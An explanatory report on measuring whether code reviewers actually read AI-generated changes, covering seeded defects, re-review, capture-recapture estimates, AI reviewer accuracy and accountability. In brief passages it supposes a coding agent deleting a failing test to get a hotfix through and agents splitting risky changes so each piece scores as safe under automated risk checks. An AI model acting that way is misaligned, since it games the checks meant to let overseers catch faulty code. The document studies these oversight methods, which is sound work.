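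In 2021, Linux kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits linked to the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had sent the project deliberately faulty changes to see whether reviewers would notice. The re-review was not blind, and most of the commits had nothing to do with that experiment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the developers judged 349 commits correct and 39 incorrect and still in need of fixing. Later commits had already fixed another 25.

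The re-reviewers knew that the commits were under suspicion, which may have made them stricter. They also had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether 39 bad commits out of 435 is worse than usual for the kernel. Mixing in a few hundred commits from other contributors would have provided a comparison, but it would also have added to the work. The official report already thanks 85 developers for their help, as a reader pointed out in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

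A re-reviewer can assess whether a change was sound, but this doesn't establish whether the first reviewer read it carefully, because a reviewer may approve a sound change unread or miss a fault despite reading with care. To help test this, the re-reviewer can also note anything an attentive reader would have asked about, such as a deleted test. The auditor then checks whether the first reviewer asked about it, in the pull request or elsewhere.

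Having an AI reviewer recheck the flagged changes would cost less, but if it found no problems, that would be weak evidence that there were none. Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers the changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, and the tools found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. The changes were to instruction files, which are unusually hard to check because no test can show that a sentence is wrong. In other evaluations that Yang and colleagues cite, which used ordinary code, detection rates ranged from 20% for a single tool on one benchmark to 77% for the best tool on another. Newer models may do better on both instruction files and ordinary code.

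### Planting known faults

Unlike the other tests, a seeded defect gives the auditor a known right answer. The auditor adds a fault to a change before review, such as a line that accepts expired discount codes, and records whether the reviewer objects.

If reviewers catch 12 of 30 seeded faults, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. The team cannot tell whether its reviewers stop a quarter of such faults or more than half. Seeding four times as many faults would roughly halve the uncertainty. For example, catching 48 of 120 gives an interval of about 32% to 49%.

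A reviewer can read a faulty line without seeing the fault, so the auditor can't count all 18 missed seeds as empty approvals. To estimate how many were empty, the auditor needs seeds that reviewers almost always catch when they read the change. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of these seeds in a practice session, where they have time and know that every change contains a fault, but only 57% at the real gate. If reviewers who skip the diff catch none, and those who read it do as well as in practice, then reviewers read 57 ÷ 95 = 60% of the changes and did not read the other 40%. Reviewers probably read less closely at the gate than in practice, so 40% should be treated as an upper limit.

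Seeds can also test the flags. Catching a seed slows a review and produces a comment, so fast, silent reviews of seeded changes will be associated with missed seeds even if speed and silence are unrelated to attention. It is therefore safer to compute the flags from the ordinary changes each person reviews, then check whether the people or hours with the most flags also miss the most seeds.

Airports have used the same idea for decades through threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Unlike those pictures, a seeded fault is real code that could end up in the product. The auditor should keep it on a separate branch that the deployment system cannot use, and have the server refuse to merge anything on a list of seeds, even if it has been approved. Someone outside the team should hold the list. Other developers and AI agents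 should not be able to build on the seeded branch, because an agent could copy the fault into another change.

Reviewers should learn immediately whether they caught a seeded defect. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a system that tells screeners when they have missed a projected image. If a screener spots one, the system removes it and the screener has to inspect the bag again. A code-review tool can likewise remove the seeded defect after the decision and request a fresh review, because approval of the seeded version should not count as approval of the clean one. Teams should not seed defects in real hotfixes, where a delay costs money and a mistake would do the most harm, but they can use them in incident drills.

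The Minnesota researchers did not ask the kernel's developers for permission. The university retracted the paper on 26 April 2021, according to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's report (2021). It later apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Readers of LWN compared the project with the fake phishing emails that employers send their staff. One replied that a senior person authorises those tests, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. An employer that wants to seed defects can meet the same standard by telling reviewers that seeded defects will appear, though not when, and by saying beforehand what it will do with the results. Reviewers who expect seeded defects may read more carefully, so the catch rate will probably be somewhat higher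 than in normal review.

### What airport screening shows about seeds

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well projected threats measure screeners' performance. They analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system placed a threat in 2.9% of the images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

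The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. When the screeners still missed more than a tenth of the images, about 100 projections per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8. Averaged over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 projections in half a year, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

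Few code reviewers would see that many seeds. Someone who reviews 500 changes a year, 3% of them seeded, would see 15 seeds a year and need almost seven years to reach 100. The exact number needed depends on how much reviewers differ. Seeds can therefore measure a team, but they will rarely give a fair score for one person.

Screeners who scored higher on projected threats were also better at finding real ones. In 1,184 covert tests, where people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners overall found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, probably because some projections look artificial and are easy to spot. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners came to recognise the images. A software team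 that reuses its seeds or makes them too obvious will overrate its reviewers in the same way.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Seeds also change what they measure, because they make faults more common. In laboratory searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established this, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers.

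Faults in code are often rare enough for this to matter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 4.5% of the AI agents' merged changes later needed a fix, and serious security faults are presumably much rarer. If 1% of a team's changes contain a serious fault and the auditor seeds another 3%, reviewers will meet such faults four times as often. This may make them more alert, in which case they will catch a larger share of faults during the audit than after the seeding stops. But reading code for meaning is a different task from searching an image, and none of these experiments tested it.

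Seeding does not reliably fix the problem it measures. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also made people report more targets that were not there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people read every scan. A team should therefore use seeds mainly for measurement.

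### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered faults from the overlap between two reviews. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, to software inspections.

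Suppose one reviewer finds 8 defects in a set of approved changes, a second finds 6, and 4 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 8, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all defects, and found 6, the total must be about 12:

estimated total = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together they found 10 different defects (8 + 6 − 4), so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Three shared defects instead of four would give an estimated total of 16, and five would give 9.6. With no shared defects, the formula gives no estimate.

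The auditor should use two new reviewers rather than count the original one, because someone who approved the changes without reading them has no findings that could overlap with another reviewer's. The estimate still shows how much the original review missed. If the original reviewer caught 3 defects in earlier versions and an estimated 12 remained in the approved ones, the original review caught 3 of about 15, or 20%. The auditor can calculate the same figure for unflagged approvals and compare the two.

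The formula assumes that the two reviewers work independently, so that finding a defect does not make it any more or less likely that the other person finds it too. Several things break this assumption:

- If the second reviewer reads the first one's comments, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Had all 6 of the second reviewer's defects been among the first one's 8, the formula would give a total of 8 and suggest that nothing was left to find.
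- If some defects are easy and others hard, both reviewers find the easy ones, which also makes the estimate too low.
- If one reviewer checks security and the other checks the user interface, they share few findings and the estimate is too high. One shared defect would give a total of 48.
- If the reviewers report problems that are not real, these rarely overlap and also raise the estimate, so someone has to confirm each defect first.

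More elaborate models allow for some of these differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models by whether they assume that some bugs are easier to find than others and whether they assume that testers differ in skill. These models need more people, though. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most teams can spare for changes they have already merged.

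The results of Yang and colleagues show that the simple formula can badly underestimate the total. Their three AI reviewers found 75, 62 and 25 of the concerns raised by humans. Together they found 132 different concerns, and all three found the same 3, so the overlaps between pairs add up to 33. With three reviewers, the formula becomes the sum of the products for each pair divided by that number: (75 × 62 + 75 × 25 + 62 × 25) ÷ 33, or about 245. The true number was at least 1,912. The tools tended to find the same relatively easy concerns and overlooked most of the rest, so their overlap made the review look more complete than it was. An auditor who runs two AI reviewers over a change therefore shouldn't treat their agreement as proof that they found most of the concerns.

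### Following changes after the merge

An auditor can also count how many flagged and unflagged changes developers revert or fix within, say, 90 days. This takes little effort because the data already exist, and it measures whether changes cause trouble, which is what the team ultimately cares about. But it needs far more changes than most teams have.

The table shows how many changes each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level. The first row uses the Linux figures from Eyolfson and colleagues for commits made at any hour and for those made after midnight.

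| Share of changes that later need a fix | Changes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25.6% against 29.4% | 2,200 |
| 3% against 4.5% | 2,500 |
| 3% against 6% | 750 |
| 10% against 25% | 100 |

False alarms increase the required sample size further. Suppose empty approvals double the failure rate from 3% to 6%. With the flag from the first example, only 47% of flagged approvals are empty, so 4.4% of flagged changes fail, against 3.1% of unflagged ones. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 3,100 changes in each group instead of 750. Since the flag marks 17% of approvals, the team would need more than 18,000 approvals. Collecting them would take three and a half years at 100 a week, so a team that finds no difference after six months has learned very little.

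Later fixes are also an incomplete record of faults. Of the 64 faulty commits in the Minnesota re-review, developers had already fixed 25, but the other 39 were still in the kernel. Counting fixes can also include changes to code that was never faulty. Eyolfson and colleagues warn that a "fix" may only adapt correct code to a change in someone else's software.

As in the older studies of thin review, differences in risk between groups of changes can mislead even a company with plenty of data. Meta's automated review pipeline accepts only changes that its own checks rate as low-risk. Developers reverted the pipeline's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the pipeline's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Because the pipeline's changes were lower-risk to begin with, these figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review.

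When failures are rare, an auditor can save work by starting from them, as Paul and colleagues did with security defects in Chromium OS. The auditor collects the changes that failed, picks similar changes that did not, and checks whether the failed changes had more flags. This avoids examining thousands of harmless approvals, but the number of failures still limits the comparison, and a small team may have only a handful a year.

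### Which test answers which question?

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do flagged approvals let more faulty changes through than unflagged ones? | Blind re-review | Whether anyone read the sound changes |
| How often do reviewers stop a fault of a known kind? | Seeded defects | How they do with faults that are rarer or harder to see |
| How many faults did review leave behind? | Two independent reviews | Faults that neither reviewer could have found |
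| Do flagged approvals cause more trouble in use? | Follow-up of reverts and fixes | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |

Planting easy-to-spot defects gives the best available estimate of the share of approvals that are empty, but only for the team as a whole. To learn whether one reviewer skipped a particular change, an auditor would need to ask that reviewer and check records outside the log.

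The tests can disagree without any being wrong. For example, a re-review may find more faults behind flagged approvals while follow-up shows no difference, because users have not yet run into those faults. Most teams can manage a re-review of about a hundred changes and a few dozen seeded faults, and should use follow-up only to check for large differences.

### Has anyone validated the flags on AI-generated code?

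The closest attempt at such a test is the follow-up study by Yu and colleagues, which trained a small neural network on reviewers' comments on AI agents' pull requests. The network predicted whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's record. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later".

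The researchers call this network a habituation classifier, but they defined the later half of the comments by position in the sequence, not by evidence that the reviewer had stopped paying attention. Comments could also look "late" because the reviewer had moved on to a different part of the code. The network also labelled about 62% of the earlier comments as late. If it had the same error rates when detecting empty approvals, and 10% of approvals were empty, only about 14% of its flags would be correct. It also cannot assess someone who approves without commenting.

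Other proposals remain untested, including the streak audits that Yu and colleagues recommend. Counting comments may work less well for agents' changes than for people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people involved in agents' pull requests often steer the agent rather than evaluate its work, so a pull request with many comments may not have been reviewed.

Some experiments meet part of the requirements for validation. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands had a known right answer but covered permission requests, not pull requests. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in human-written code and tracked reviewers' eye movements, but did not score which reviewers found them. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues still called for controlled experiments on approval decisions and for studies that link review practices to what happens after the merge.

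## What should a team change when approvals are empty?

A team that finds many empty approvals should probably ask people to approve fewer changes, and give them enough time and authority to refuse one. The evidence is indirect, because no study cited here tested whether any remedy reduces empty approvals of AI-generated code.

Engineers disagree about how to fix empty approvals. Some want to improve human review with smaller changes, lighter workloads and extra reviewers. Others would leave most changes to tests and AI reviewers and have people read only the risky ones. Still others want a person to approve every change so that someone is accountable for it.

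### Smaller changes

Reviewers did not find more faults when a change was split up in a controlled experiment by di Biase and colleagues, although splitting large changes is common advice. The 28 participants, who were developers and students, reviewed about 100 changed lines from a small arcade game. The lines combined a new feature with a refactor and contained three planted faults. Half received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the feature and the refactor separately.

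| Result for each group of 14 | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Fewer false alarms save authors some work, but the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so the reduction could be due to chance. Both groups missed more than half of the planted faults, even though they had no deadline.

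A hundred lines is already a short change, so the experiment does not show what happens when a team splits a 1,000-line change. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers did better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones.

Splitting can also cause problems. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google that tried to divide a huge, partly AI-generated feature. Some pieces could not merge before others, and one of those was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. Ten small pull requests also need ten approvals, which could lead to more empty approvals if repetition dulls reviewers' attention. Asking an agent for one small, self-contained change at a time avoids some of these problems.

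### Lighter loads and rotation

A team can estimate how much code its reviewers can read. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for two hours a day gets through 800 lines. If agents send that person 2,400 lines a day, the team has to cut the amount of code to a third, triple the reviewing time, or accept that most of the code goes unread.

Capping the number of agent-written pull requests open at once works better than capping daily approvals alone, because it slows the people and agents producing the code. If 12 changes arrive each day and reviewers can approve only ten, 40 changes will be waiting after 20 working days, and colleagues will start asking for quick approvals. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also proposed controls on the review queue.

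The best evidence for lighter review loads is the Mozilla study, in which reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs. However, this was only a correlation, and the code was written by humans. Boonstra's team noticed developers approving agents' small requests by reflex, and introduced quiet hours so that requests would not reach people in the evenings and at weekends. Boonstra gives no figures on whether this helped. Quiet hours also cannot apply to an on-call engineer who is fixing a checkout page that is down.

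Regularly changing who reviews what might interrupt a habit of approving, but none of the studies cited here tested this on code reviewers. It could also make reviews less useful by assigning them to people who don't know the code. Di Biase and colleagues cite research by Bosu, Greiler and Bird in which developers who had previously changed a file made a higher proportion of useful comments on it. A team could limit that harm by rotating reviews among people who already know the same part of the code.

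### A second reviewer at night, or a second look in the morning

A second reviewer helps most when working independently. If two reviewers each catch half of all faults, and one catching a fault makes the other no more or less likely to catch it, together they catch 75%. If the second reviewer approves because the first one did, the pair still catches only 50%. A review tool could therefore hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided.

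Companies sometimes add reviewers after an outage, but that does not show that extra review works. According to The Stack, Amazon's cloud business said it had moved to ensure "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption to one of its services, but it did not specify who counts as a peer. A separate press report that Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to sign off on colleagues' AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) and called reports of new approval requirements false in its own statement.

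A team that doesn't want to wake a second person for every hotfix may prefer to re-review night hotfixes the next morning. In the checkout example, someone who took no part in the incident would read the fourteen lines at 10:00 and could revert them. By then, any fault would have been live for almost eight hours. But emergency fixes often become permanent, so a late review can still prevent months of trouble.

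Hospitals do something similar when consultants reread overnight scans. These second readings find problems, but that is not evidence that morning is a better time to read them.

The morning review can become empty too. If reviewers sign off on 50 overnight hotfixes without changing any, the fixes may all have been sound, or nobody may have read them. To help tell which, a team could plant faults in some code changes during incident drills and include those changes in the morning review.

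### Reading only the risky changes

People who argue for removing some approvals often cite DORA, a research programme on software delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises findings from 2019 on approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a committee that authorises releases (a change advisory board). Organisations with such approval delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. Slow approvals also led teams to release larger batches less often, which was associated with more failures. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

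These are correlations, and an organisation with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing. The 2.6 figure is also partly circular, because DORA's performance measures include release speed and frequency, and waiting for a committee lowers both.

DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch problems early and extra scrutiny for risky changes. Its findings are therefore evidence against sending AI-generated code to a distant manager for a signature, but not against having a teammate read it. DORA also suggests making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove the need for a less strict process at night.

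Whether people should read only risky changes depends on how well software can identify them and how much better people review when they have time. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes would cause an incident. The risk score from Meta's example would flag 100 changes, including six of those ten. Reviewers who read those 100 carefully and caught 60% of the faults would stop 3.6 incidents on average. If they hurried through all 1,000 and caught 30% of the faults, they would stop three. If they approved 40% of the changes without reading them and caught 30% of the faults in the rest, they would stop 1.8.

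The 60% and 30% are close to the shares of faults that slow and fast readers caught in Kemerer and Paulk's data on programmers checking their own code. With this risk score, reading every change is better only if reviewers then catch more than 36% of faults. Reading only flagged changes may also make reviewers less likely to miss a dangerous one, because dangerous changes make up 6% of the flagged group but only 1% of all changes. People searching images miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

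However, no person would see the four dangerous changes that the score missed, so tests and AI reviewers would have to catch them. Authors and agents could also learn to split a risky change into pieces that each score as safe. Some code would still need a human approver, such as code covered by rules that require a second person.

### How good is an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer adds most to a test suite when it catches faults the tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how well three Claude 5.5 models do this. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests.

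The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. The researchers ran each model at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
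| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong patches. Suppose 1,000 patches have passed their tests and 167 of them are wrong, about the share Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. Opus at high effort would reject 91 of the wrong patches and accept the other 76. It would also reject 48 correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before the review to 8.8% among those accepted. That is good value at 12 cents a review, but a person who looked only at the rejected patches would miss the 76 wrong ones that were accepted.

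An AI reviewer can also approve a change with very little checking. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those patches were wrong. A team that uses AI reviewers should therefore record the effort setting as well as the verdict.

However, the miss rates may be overstated. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Opus could also often reproduce Django's official fixes from memory, and it accepted wrong patches more often when it seemed to rely on that memory. Its results could differ on a company's private code, which it would not have memorised in the same way.

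The patches in the study had also already passed tests, so its figures do not apply to easier faults. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might have missed more of the wrong patches, especially if they relied on the passing tests.

### Does a human approver make anyone accountable?

Some practitioners want a person to approve every change mainly for accountability. Respondents to the survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected more automation but still thought human oversight was necessary, and some mentioned legal exposure. Some open-source projects also require human involvement. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had an AI policy, and 74% of those policies included this requirement.

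Kamalı and colleagues propose a review process in which AI agents do much of the checking but only a person can merge a change. Every AI classification stays linked to the person who authorised the deployment. They acknowledge that if an AI reviewer wrongly reports that a change is secure, and a developer trusts the report and approves the change, it is hard to say who is liable for the resulting failure.

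Critics reply that such a rule can lead to blame for someone who had no real chance to catch the fault. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest human operator is the easiest person to sue but often not the most culpable.

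A common example is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reports that investigators named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and the system's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company.

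Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies demand, and that such policies can then make faulty systems seem acceptable.

In the hotfix example, if the agent had deleted the failing test, the colleague could have seen that in the fourteen changed lines, and it would be fair to ask why he didn't object. If the fault appeared only when thousands of customers paid at once, he could hardly have found it by reading the code. Blaming him for that would also draw attention away from whoever decided that one sleepy reviewer was enough protection.

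*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control. For an approver, control would include enough time, access to the relevant code, the knowledge to judge it and the freedom to refuse. A refusal must also stop the change, so an approver lacks control if an administrator routinely merges changes despite objections.

A company could hold the person who requested a change responsible for it, rather than the approver, since the requester chose the task and could test the result before asking for approval. In writings collected by *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison criticises people who leave huge, untested pull requests for colleagues to sort out. He thinks whoever submits code should include proof that it works. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp,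 wants a thorough manual review of all AI-written code before release, while the developer Peter Steinberger reads little code and concentrates on the structure of the system.

### A regulator's test for real human involvement

UK law sets extra conditions for significant decisions about people, such as rejecting a job application, when a computer makes them alone. An employer cannot avoid those conditions by having someone click a button to approve the decisions. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

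The ICO applied this test to employers who used software to score job applicants. Most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions. In one case, the software marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped those rejections, although other candidates in the same process may have received a real review. A code reviewer who reads changes that fail tests but approves passing changes with little review could show the same pattern.

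The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for audits, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log when they override the AI and why. It also asks for a process to re-review decisions, for instance if one reviewer has behaved badly. It suggests considering "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether the human review is meaningful, much as a team might seed defects in code to test its reviewers.

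These rules cover decisions about people and do not apply to an ordinary code change. The ICO gives no evidence that organisations that follow them catch more mistakes. Its guidance is still a useful example of an official body looking at what reviewers do instead of treating an approval as enough.

### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that helps an auditor find empty approvals can stop working once reviewers have to meet it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a general pattern in which a score that stands in for quality keeps rising after quality has peaked. None of the studies cited here tested the following rules on code reviewers, but it is easy to see how people could get around them.

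Suppose a team requires reviewers to keep a change open for at least five minutes. Someone with 12 changes waiting can open them all in separate tabs, do something else, and come back to approve them all. The log then shows 12 reviews of more than five minutes each. The team has also lost a warning sign, because approvals that used to take 20 seconds now look careful.

A comment quota has a similar effect. Reviewers can meet it with "nice work", a remark about a variable name, or a comment written by an AI tool. Authors then have to read useless comments, and empty approvals become harder to spot. A quota for rejections would be worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound changes.

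Speed targets discourage careful review. AWS's *Design adaptive approval workflows without compromising safety* recommends measuring how long changes take to submit, review, approve and deploy. These measurements can reveal a slow process, but reviewers can shorten the approval time by reading less.

Seeded defects are harder to game because a reviewer has to find the fault to get credit. Reviewers could still warn each other about them, and a team that rewards catches too generously may get more false alarms.

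Scores for individual reviewers are unreliable, and a reviewer who fears a bad score might avoid difficult changes, or stop reading code in their own editor because the review page doesn't record it. The records also show when someone works, how quickly, and how they perform late at night, which many employees would regard as surveillance.

A team can reduce these problems by reporting results for the whole group, telling reviewers what it records and why, limiting who can see named records, and deleting them after the audit.

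In the UK, records that identify an employee are personal data, so data protection law applies to the audit. If a manager disciplined people solely because software had flagged their reviews, the ICO's test could also apply to that decision.
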